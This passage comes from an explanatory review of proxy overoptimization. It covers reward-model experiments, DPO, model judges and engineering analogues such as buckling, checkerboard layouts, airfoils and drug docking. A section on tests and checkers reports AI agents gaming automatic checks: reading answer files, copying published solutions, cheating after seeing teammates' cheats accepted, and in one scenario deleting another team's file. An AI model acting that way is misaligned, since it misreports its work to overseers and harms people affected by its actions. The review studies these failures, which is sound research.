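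Sometimes the prior can be estimated from the options themselves, as in the hierarchical Bayesian analysis that Smith and Winkler used. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a similar proposal published a year after theirs. The nine labels have a variance of about 72, and the dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, so the contents of the boxes probably vary little. With a prior estimated from the labels, the box labelled 60 is expected to hold about 49 coins, which is correctly below 50. Nine boxes are few for such an estimate, but it works here because the boxes are comparable and the source of the errors is known.

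### Calibration on outputs that only a strong search finds

A proxy is calibrated on a set of outputs if the outputs that receive each score have an average true value equal to that score. Someone who has outputs with judged true values can calibrate a proxy by replacing each score with the average true value of the outputs that received it. In Gans's example, this would move output C from the top of the ranking to the bottom once people had judged a few copies of it.

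But the correction applies only to the kinds of outputs in the sample, so calibration on ordinary samples would not have covered the high-scoring text that Kwa and colleagues found by editing tokens. Developers can have people judge the search's results and then correct the proxy, but the next search may find different errors, as happened when Nguyen and colleagues retrained their MNIST network on its fooling images.

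A prior is supposed to cover these unseen outputs. Demski, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), objects that the conditional-mean argument works only if the prior is right. Bayesian proofs often assume only that at least one of the hypotheses under consideration is exactly true. Demski considers even this unrealistic, because the world is more complicated than any model a system inside it could hold. Experience can correct a tendency to overestimate common outputs but gives little protection against errors on extreme ones. The *AISC team report* (2023) accepts that maximizing expected value under ideal beliefs would be optimal, but concludes that choosing the prior and updating it are both too hard in practice.

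Demski also doubts that uncertainty about the goal makes an optimizer cautious. Suppose an optimizer splits a budget between a and b, with a 60% chance that people value only a and a 40% chance that they value only b. Expected true value is then 0.6a + 0.4b, so the optimizer spends everything on a. Armstrong replied that this assumes value is roughly linear in resources. If people instead value either √a or √b, with the same probabilities, the best split is about 69% for a and 31% for b. Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) treats diminishing returns as one factor in whether maximizing a proxy is a good idea.

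Knowledge about the shape of people's values can protect things that a simpler proxy would sacrifice, but only if someone puts that knowledge into the prior and includes the right variables. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* concedes that if an AI's goal refers only to world GDP and human survival, no function of those two variables will make it care about happiness.

Ordinary reward models do none of this. They give unfamiliar text a single score with no allowance for uncertainty. By contrast, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a model in which a response that appears in no comparison keeps the average expected value, so an optimizer that uses the data correctly has no reason to prefer it.

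The choice of evidence also explains how the conditional-mean argument and the theorem of Marklund and colleagues can both be correct. Their theorem applies even to a proxy that equals the expected true reward given everything the designer put into it. But their agent also knows its environment, and a fixed proxy does not account for what that knowledge implies about people's values. In their model, uninformed policies do fairly well, so if such a policy leads to an outcome, that is evidence that the outcome is good. An agent that used this evidence could always choose an uninformed policy, so its expected true reward would be at least V₀ and the catastrophe would not occur. Marklund and colleagues limit their result to rewards fixed in advance, and they suggest learning from the environment as one way to avoid the catastrophe. Such learning also requires a prior, in this case about how the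 present state of the world reflects what people want.

Experiments can show whether a particular proxy was calibrated. If it was, average true value would rise with the average score at every level of optimization pressure. A single fall in true value could be bad luck, since even a calibrated proxy is right only on average. But if true value falls repeatedly while the score rises, the proxy was not calibrated on the outputs that the search reached. Someone with the same data and a better prior might still have built a calibrated one.

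## Does the true value fall or only stop rising? Experiments with reward models

Most later work builds on an experiment in which Gao and colleagues found that true value rose and then fell. Other researchers had seen such falls but had rarely measured them carefully, because each data point requires many human judgements.

The gold model that stood in for human judges had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The policy, the language model being optimized, had 1.2 billion in most runs and had already learned from human-written examples to follow instructions. The researchers collected 100,000 pairs of its answers and always marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained the proxies on the rest. They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n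 or reinforcement learning.

To put the scores on a common scale, they shifted each model's scores so that the unoptimized policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. They also rescaled each proxy to predict the gold model's preferences on held-out comparisons as well as possible, so the proxies were about as well calibrated on ordinary answers as a single rescaling could make them. Under optimization, the gold score still peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

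### The two curves

Two short formulas fitted the gold score R. Both use d, the square root of the KL distance:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the optimization method. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). It falls back to its starting value at d = α/β, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value about 2.7 times as far out.

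Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The peak is then at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws:

| n | KL distance (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Ten draws achieve most of the gain, and using 1,000 would lose only 5% of it. Optimizing too far does more harm in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. According to the formula, training for 2.7 times as long as the best run would erase the entire gain.

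Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This was a demanding test because, in a case like the one above, most of the fall happens beyond n = 1,000. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. They chose it after seeing all the data, then checked that a fit to the early part of each run predicted the later part. The formula also can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but a version with a finite slope there predicted the later scores much worse. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

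The curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can look very different. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy score was highest for "A sponge", at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy score was highest for a description of a tornado, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34.

### What moves the peak

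Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size, so a larger proxy's only advantage was a later and higher peak.

More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. New comparisons therefore helped much more than extra training on old ones. Aouad and colleagues later found that the peak gold score grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

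Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL distance, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, even though a more capable policy might be expected to exploit a proxy faster. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, so the result is weak evidence about far larger models.

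They also tried adding a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. Training then settled closer to that point, but the gold score at any given distance was the same as without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. The policy also reached a higher proxy score at the same distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

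Their formula also gives an estimate of what developers would gain by replacing the proxy during training. Suppose they cover a distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The last term is the benefit of the new reward models, and it grows only with the logarithm of their number. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expect it to fail once the stages become very short.

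### Why Gaussian noise can't explain the fall

If true value and error were independent and Gaussian, expected true value would rise in proportion to the proxy score, as the earlier formula showed, and nearly linearly with d. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by s standard deviations, without changing its spread, takes a KL distance of s²/2, so s equals √2 × d. With a standard deviation of 1 for true value and 0.5 for error, the proxy score would rise by 1.58 for each unit of d, and true value by 1.26. Other variances would change the two slopes but could not make true value fall.

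The proxy score rose roughly in a straight line, with a slope larger than α. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to the selection of noise, which is regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to outputs leaving the region covered by the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer helps. On this reading, β shrinks in larger proxies because they are more robust.

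Gao and colleagues' reading of α is well supported, since the Gaussian model predicts a straight line. The evidence for their reading of β is weaker, because heavy-tailed errors, or errors that depend on true value, could also have made true value fall. They note a resemblance to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the proxy omits part of the goal. The fitted curves rule out independent Gaussian error as the whole explanation, but they don't show which of the other explanations is right.

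### Human raters

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had already seen the same pattern with human raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained language models to summarize posts, optimized them to different degrees against a reward model, and had people compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization made the summaries better, but heavier optimization made them worse, while the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences, so true value was falling and the policy with the higher score would tend to be the worse one.

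Reward models in the same study did well on ordinary comparisons. When people had edited a summary to improve it, a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and other people preferred it 84.1% of the time.

Few researchers have traced such curves since, because human ratings are expensive. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) used human ratings in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, but only for KL distances up to 0.1 nats, about half the distance best-of-2 produces. They also proved that for gentle optimization, human-rated quality changes by approximately A√KL + B × KL. This has the same form as the best-of-n curve, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. Many kinds of error would therefore produce that curve near the starting point, but it is more surprising that the curve still fit at 10 nats.

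### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the policy on the comparisons themselves, making each preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with changes measured against a frozen copy of the original model. This still involves a proxy because the policy acts as its own reward model. An answer's score is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability.

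Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two similar methods on summarization. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each at seven settings for how far the model could move from the original. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset. Under all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL distance from the original model grew. Models with more freedom to move often did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. They had not yet seen any comparison twice, so memorizing repeated examples could not explain the decline.

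The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest deteriorated less. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly mattered, but that larger reward models resist optimization better. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so the two results are probably compatible.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL distance. The best-of-n formula, a parabola in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. So the rise and fall is much better established than the exact shape of the curve. Rafailov and colleagues also tried penalizing length, a feature that DPO is known to exaggerate, but performance still rose and then fell.

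### Model judges in 2026

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, either to compare two answers or to grade one against a rubric. Two studies from 2026 tracked true value throughout training against such judges, though both measured it with another model.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested reward models on creative writing. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges, some that gave a verdict immediately and others that wrote out their reasoning first. They then trained policies on fresh pairs of stories that a small judge had ranked.

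With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and a policy of the same size, the policy's gold Elo rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460, while its rating from the small judge rose. On the usual Elo scale, a 302-point deficit means the final policy would win only about 15% of comparisons with the policy at its peak. An untrained judge of the same kind agreed with the gold judge on only 60.0% of ordinary pairs, compared with 83.2% for the trained judge. Yet the policy trained with the untrained judge had a gold rating of 542 at step 460, compared with 501 for the policy trained with the trained judge.

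Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on ordinary pairs at every size, but judges that answered at once produced policies with a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. The researchers trained the two kinds with different methods, so this doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit. But it again shows that accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to the results of optimization, as Ding and colleagues found with image metrics. Rafailov and colleagues also found this with DPO, where the policy's accuracy as a reward model had almost no relation to its win rate.

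In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, they gave the model questions from a separate benchmark and had both GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. The stronger model cost about 20 times as much, so they used it only for measurement. In medicine, the gold score of the largest model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The decline was much larger in science:

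| Parameters | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

Each peak is the highest of about 30 measurements, so the optimizer's curse probably makes it slightly too high. This could explain part of the three-point decline in medicine but could hardly explain the 17-point decline in science. Dropping a random half of the criteria at each training step made the rubric harder to exploit, but it only reduced the largest model's decline in science from its peak to step 600 to 16.4 points, compared with 21.5 without this change.

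A proxy score can also rise while true value stays the same. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic process revised the prompt given to a language model. After one revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects. This is one before-and-after comparison, so it can't show whether further revisions would have done harm.

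### When the gold standard is itself a proxy

In the studies by Gao and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues, the gold model supplied the labels used to train the proxies, so a fall in the gold score is a real fall in the quantity that the proxies were trained to predict. These studies are therefore the least open to the objection that these curves only show a difference between two models' scores. They would be valid demonstrations of how a learned proxy fails even if the gold model's scores were a very poor guide to quality.

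But people might not have seen the same fall, or seen it at the same point. With 30,000 draws, the winning answer to the riddle about holes and water was a description of a pothole. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than "A sponge". So the gold score recovered on this prompt, although the answer was wrong.

Errors in the gold model can bias the curve in either direction. If the proxy and gold models share a weakness, exploiting it raises both scores, and quality as judged by people would peak before the gold score does. Gao and colleagues give correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real training. Heavily optimized outputs are also unusual for the gold model, so it may score them too low because they are strange rather than bad.

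Yang and colleagues' result is more exposed to this problem, since their gold judge did not supply the training judge's labels. They correctly argue that a fixed bias in either judge would move its whole curve up or down, and couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. They concede that a bias that grows as the answers change could. They also found that answers became less varied and more like templates late in training, which is evidence that quality really fell. Raychev and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with a different learned judge, and the results were inconclusive overall.

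The best evidence that true value falls comes from experiments without a gold model. Human ratings fell in the summarization study, and Gui and colleagues found a similar decline in coding tasks where a program checked the answers. There is much less evidence about where the peak lies when humans judge the output, because nearly every published value of α and β is based on a model's scores.

### Tests, checkers and answer keys

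For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the judge with a program that checks the final answer or runs tests. The reward then no longer depends on the judge's taste, but it is still a proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such a program checks only the outcome, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

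An answer key can also measure true value when the proxy rewards something else. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

Nearly all of this fall came from missing answers. The instructions told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of responses that did so dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and by the end of training most of them reached that limit. The model may have learned to avoid giving an answer, or it may have reached the limit before it could give one. Sahoo and Shenk say that a test with a higher limit would separate the two explanations. Either way, the length reward caused the fall, but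 we can infer little about the model's legal reasoning from the size of the fall.

Their evidence for the shape of the curve comes from only three early checkpoints. Accuracy was 50%, 44% and 33% at steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, with no sign of an initial rise. With only 84 questions in the test, each figure is uncertain by about 11 points either way. Still, an immediate fall would not be surprising, because the untrained model scored at chance level overall and nothing suggests that jargon or length was associated with correct answers to begin with.

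In the experiments described so far, the policy could only produce text. Agents can also edit files, read the tests and search the web for solutions. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate the proxy. Recent studies show that models now do this often, but the studies count failures instead of tracing a curve.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed the automatic check on 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some found published solutions online or read the answer from the test system's files. The strictest instruction against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

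How often agents cheat also depends on what they have seen. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

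In December 2026, the security startup behind Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published cheating rates for 20 models across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

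The problem persists in current systems, at rates that vary enormously between them. We can't infer from these rates how the problem changes with optimization pressure, because the models differ in their training data, their rewards and how hard their developers worked to prevent cheating. A low rate could mean a better proxy or less pressure. The counts also depend on the detector. NIST, the US standards agency, describes its figures as detections by its current tool, not absolute rates.

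Cheating lowers true value only if it replaces honest solutions, so a high cheating rate alone does not show that true value has fallen. If an agent cheats only on tasks it would otherwise fail, the pass rate overstates its ability, but it solves as many tasks honestly as before. The audit by Kouremetis measured the pass rate and the honest solution rate, which are both needed to tell these cases apart, but only for finished models. Repeating the audit on successive checkpoints of a single training run would show whether honest solutions become rarer as the pass rate rises.

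## Do hand-built models fail the same way? Optimal designs in engineering

Nearly all the proxies in those experiments were neural networks, so the decline in true value might come from learned scores rather than from optimization. Engineering is a useful comparison because engineers have spent decades optimizing designs against hand-written models, mostly based on physics. They trusted these models for predicting accurately how ordinary designs would perform. Optimization still led to bad designs, for reasons that are usually easier to trace than in a neural network.

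### Columns with two ways to buckle

A thin-walled column under compression can buckle overall, by bowing sideways, or locally, by rippling in its walls. Suppose a designer has a fixed amount of metal for a square tube and can choose only its width, w. A wider tube resists bowing better, so its overall buckling load rises as w². But its walls are thinner, so its local buckling load falls as 1/w⁴. The designer maximizes the lower of the two loads, which is highest where they are equal. We use units in which that width and both loads there equal 1.

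Standard linear buckling theory assumes a perfectly straight column and treats the two forms of buckling, or modes, separately. *Mode Interaction in Structures* describes a column studied by van der Neut in which neither mode is dangerous alone, but at certain ratios of the two buckling loads, the modes interact and make the column sensitive to small imperfections. Koiter, and Thompson and Hunt, later developed more general theories of this interaction.

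A simple energy formula shows how much strength a column can lose. Let x and y be the sizes of the two deflections, λ the load, λ₁ and λ₂ the two buckling loads, and ε the size of the initial imperfection:

E = ½(λ₁ − λ)x² + ½(λ₂ − λ)y² + ¼x⁴ + ¼y⁴ − (3/2)x²y² − ε(x + y)/√2

The fourth powers make each mode stiffen as it grows. The product term makes each mode weaken the other, and its coefficient of 3/2 is only illustrative. If both buckling loads equal 1, the deflections grow together. Writing x = y = q/√2 and setting the derivative of the energy to zero gives

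λ = 1 − q² − ε/q

The column collapses at the highest load this formula allows, which occurs when q³ = ε/2. The loss of strength is therefore

1 − λ = 3(ε/2)^(2/3) ≈ 1.9 ε^(2/3)

An imperfection of 0.001 reduces the column's strength by 1.9%, one of 0.01 by 8.8%, and one of 0.03 by 18%. In Koiter's theory, this loss grows as the two-thirds power of the imperfection, so making the imperfection ten times smaller reduces the loss by a factor of only 4.6. For structures that buckle more easily to one side than to the other, the exponent is 1/2, and the same improvement in manufacturing reduces the loss by a factor of only 3.2.

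A tube 5% narrower than the optimum has buckling loads of 0.90 and 1.23. With an imperfection of 0.03, the same energy formula predicts that it collapses at a load of 0.85, while the optimal tube collapses at 0.82. Widening the tube to the optimum therefore raises its calculated strength without imperfections by 11% but lowers its strength with this imperfection by 4%.

Laboratory tests confirm that the interaction occurs in optimized structures. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues compressed five aluminium panels that a program based on linear theory had optimized. The final failure of every panel involved significant interaction between modes. Losses in real structures can be much larger than in the example. A lattice dome in Bucharest failed at an estimated 40% of the theoretical load for a perfect dome. This shows how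 harmful imperfections can be, but it doesn't show that optimization caused the failure.

The gap between the two buckling loads protects the column, but it does not increase the proxy score, so the optimizer closes it. The same kind of failure occurs in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model when the proxy omits attributes.

### Checkerboards

To find the stiffest layout for a given weight of material, engineers often divide an area into small squares (finite elements) and use a program to choose which ones to fill. The simplest square element has a node at each corner, and the program estimates movement inside the square by interpolating between the nodes. Programs that use this element often produce layouts with large areas of checkerboard. In the model, a checkerboard is as stiff as any arrangement of that much material can be. A real checkerboard has almost no stiffness, because its filled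 squares touch only at their corners.

The error comes from how forces add up at the nodes. Suppose the program stretches a checkerboard uniformly. Two diagonally opposite filled squares meet at each node and pull on it with equal and opposite forces, so every node is in balance. The calculated stiffness is then the average of the filled and empty squares, or half that of solid material. A real sheet would give way around the corners, but interpolating between four nodes can't represent that movement.

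Many programs allow partly filled squares during the search but penalize them so that the final squares are full or empty. A common rule makes stiffness proportional to the cube of density, so half-dense material has one eighth of the stiffness of solid material. A checkerboard of full and empty squares weighs the same as half-dense material but is calculated to have half the stiffness of solid material, four times as much. These values don't depend on the size of the squares, so a finer mesh only produces a finer checkerboard.

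This case supports the extrapolation view. The four-node element works well where the material varies smoothly, but the optimizer moves to a checkerboard pattern, where the element works poorly. Random testing would be very unlikely to expose the problem at full scale, since filling a 10-by-10 grid at random produces a perfect checkerboard about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts.

Because the model is explicit, engineers could find the fault and correct it. Long, Loveday and Groenwold compared how stiff a checkerboard appears with different types of element. Elements with extra nodes reduce the false stiffness but take more computing time. Averaging each square with its neighbours takes less, but it also blurs edges and rules out fine details that might have been useful.

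### Airfoils with a bump for every test condition

*Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) starts from a wing section that Drela had designed by traditional methods for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. A program then changed the section's shape to minimize drag at one lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift a wing produces for its size and speed.

With 40 free parameters, the calculated drag at that condition fell by 13% according to the text, or 16% according to the printed drag figures. But the new section was better only over a narrow range of lift, which shrank almost to nothing as the program adjusted more parameters. Drela concluded that the optimized sections got considerably worse in practice as the number of parameters rose.

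At the chosen condition, air separates from the surface and forms a small bubble that increases drag, so the program added a bump to the surface that filled the bubble's space. But the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump and formed an even bigger bubble, while at higher lift, friction drag rose quickly and the wing soon stalled.

Drela then minimized a weighted average of the drag at two lift coefficients, and the program produced two bumps. With six lift coefficients, it produced six bumps. The extra drag between the chosen conditions shrank each time but didn't disappear. The second example was a wing section for faster flight. Optimizing it for one speed reduced drag at that speed by 37% but increased it considerably at lower speeds.

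These results all come from the same flow model, so they don't depend on the model being wrong at the chosen condition. The program found a shape that, according to the model, had low drag there but performed worse at conditions the objective omitted. The constraints were also incomplete. When Drela fixed the thickness of the faster wing at one point, the optimizer kept that point thick and thinned the wing around it, leaving too little depth for the main structural box. Drela says this problem was not obvious at the outset.

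### Linear programs with huge terms that cancel

A linear program minimizes a weighted sum of quantities, subject to limits on other weighted sums. Companies use linear programs to plan production and allocate resources. An optimal solution usually lies at a corner of the allowed region, where it meets several limits exactly.

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection. They assumed that coefficients such as −15.79081 were measurements or estimates, and changed them at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the original solution then violated at least one limit by more than 50%. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) reports that the violation exceeded 100% in six of those 13. The worst violation was 210,000%, in a problem called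 PILOT4.

One limit in PILOT4 requires a sum to be at least 23.4. At the optimum, the sum is one term of 104,958 minus seven terms that total 104,935. The coefficient of the large term is exactly 1 and probably reflects the structure of the problem, but the others are uncertain. If all seven are off by 0.1% in the worst direction, the sum falls by 105, or about 450% of the required amount. With independent random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution violates the limit half the time, and 18% of the time it does so by more than 150% of the required amount.

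The statistical view explains this case best, although the tail of the error isn't the cause. Each coefficient's error is small and bounded, but the solution magnifies these errors because it relies on huge quantities that nearly cancel. The spread of the total error therefore depends on which solution the optimizer chooses. Gui and colleagues found that this kind of dependence can make selection harmful even when the errors are Gaussian. Here the proxy doesn't penalize solutions with a wide spread, because it treats every coefficient as exact.

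### Virtual drug screening

Drug researchers use docking programs to decide which molecules to make. The program places a virtual molecule in a pocket of a protein, tries many positions, and scores how well it fits. Chemists then synthesize and test some of the highest scorers. This process is close to best-of-n, where n is the number of molecules scored and is now in the billions.

Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, found that scores improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of molecules. In the largest libraries, the very best scores improved faster, but the molecules with those scores ranked highly because of faults in the scoring function. In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against a protein, the σ2 receptor, over 98% of the top 100 had hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. For another protein, the main fault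 was that the program allowed molecules bent into strained shapes. Such artifacts almost disappeared below the top 100,000.

They illustrate the effect of library size with an artifact that affects one molecule in 100,000. A library of a million contains about ten of them, which would make up 10% of the top 100. A library of a billion contains 10,000, enough to fill the top 100. In their simulations, a team that could test only a few hundred top-ranked molecules began to have problems as the library approached one billion. Tests on small sets of known molecules rarely find such artifacts beforehand, because they are rare and vary from protein to protein.

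This closely resembles the earlier example in which one output in 1,000 had an inflated score, and it is the strongest engineering evidence for the statistical view. Lyu and colleagues distinguish these artifacts from ordinary overestimates, which are common and spread more evenly through the ranking.

*Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) later tested whether independent scoring methods could identify the artifacts, by rescoring top-ranked molecules and flagging the outliers. According to Practical Fragments (2024), a blog about drug discovery, the researchers made 128 very high scorers and tested them against AmpC, a bacterial enzyme. None of the 39 flagged molecules worked at the concentration tested, while 51 of the other 89 did.

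So far, though, larger libraries have given better results. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports that going from 99 million to 1.7 billion molecules doubled the share of tested molecules that inhibited AmpC. Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, then searched 13.2 billion. They found 27 strong inhibitors among 187 molecules from that search, compared with 11 among the 187 top scorers of those tested from the 1.7 billion. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports a similar improvement with another protein, though the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library.

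The artifacts in the top 100 don't contradict the better laboratory results. In the AmpC searches, chemists excluded molecules with the wrong electric charge, applied further filters and inspected candidates before making any. The improvement therefore shows that a larger search can give better results when people remove the artifacts, but it doesn't show that the highest-scoring molecules are safe choices.

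### Safety margins and multiple conditions

The oldest protection is a safety margin. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski say that engineers designing structures such as railway bridges usually increase dimensions like bar thickness by 30% to 50%, which adds material and weight. A margin works if the model is wrong by a moderate factor, as in the buckling example. A dome that fails at 40% of its calculated load would need to be designed for 2.5 times the load it has to carry. No reasonable margin would make a checkerboard design work.

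Engineers can also include imperfections in the calculation. In *Optimum Design and Testing of a Post-Buckled Stiffened Panel*, Lillico, Butler and colleagues allowed for an initial imperfection and designed the panel's skin to buckle first, leaving a reserve of strength. Including imperfections makes the optimization harder, as Bushnell and Rankin (2006) describe in *Difficulties in Optimization of Imperfect Stiffened Cylindrical Shells*.

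The usual remedy for airfoils is to optimize for several conditions at once. Drela optimized for four speeds and obtained what looked like an attractive improvement on the faster wing section. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* describes an earlier method that minimizes drag at one speed while limiting it at another.

Drela estimates that the number of conditions needed to get a smooth shape grows in proportion to the number of free parameters. Each added condition requires more computation, so the computation grows quickly as the optimizer is given more freedom. Using fewer parameters reduces the computation but may exclude the best designs. Someone also has to choose the conditions and their weights, and Drela found no reliable way to do this without experience of similar problems.

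### Robust optimization

Robust optimization replaces a single set of assumed data with a set U of possible data. The optimizer then looks for the design x with the best worst-case result:

minimize over x the maximum over ζ in U of f(x, ζ)

Here f is the cost, ζ is one possible version of the data, and the design must satisfy every constraint for every ζ in U. Suppose a linear program requires Σ aⱼxⱼ ≥ b, and each coefficient may be wrong by a fraction ε. The robust version of the constraint is

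Σ aⱼxⱼ − ε Σ |aⱼxⱼ| ≥ b

The second sum adds the sizes of the terms, so terms that cancel in the first sum still count. For the seven uncertain terms in PILOT4, with ε = 0.001, it requires a reserve of 105, which the original solution doesn't have.

If the errors are random and independent, they are unlikely to all point in the worst direction. Engineers can then replace Σ|aⱼxⱼ| with a multiple of √Σ(aⱼxⱼ)², which usually requires a smaller reserve. This is safe only if the engineers have good reason to think the errors are random and light-tailed.

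Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, compared the two versions on an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The optimizer chose how much to amplify each ring, aiming for a signal of 0.9 to 1 in the desired directions and as little as possible elsewhere. The table shows the strongest unwanted signal, with ranges from 100 random trials:

| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
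|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust to random errors | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
| Robust to worst-case errors | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

An error of 0.1% in the amplification makes the ordinary optimum useless. Errors this small can produce a signal of 536 only if the rings' contributions total more than half a million in size and mostly cancel, as the terms do in PILOT4. A design that protects against random errors has an unwanted signal 3.6 times stronger when there are no errors, but errors barely change it.

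Protecting against errors often sacrifices much less performance. For the NETLIB problems, protecting against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective value by more than 1%. With errors of 1%, 27 of the 90 original solutions failed badly, and protection worsened the objective value by up to 10%. In another example, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski optimized a framework of bars for a single load. An unplanned load only 1% as large deformed it 17 times as much as the planned load did. A robust version deformed only 0.2% more under the planned load and held up well under small unplanned ones.

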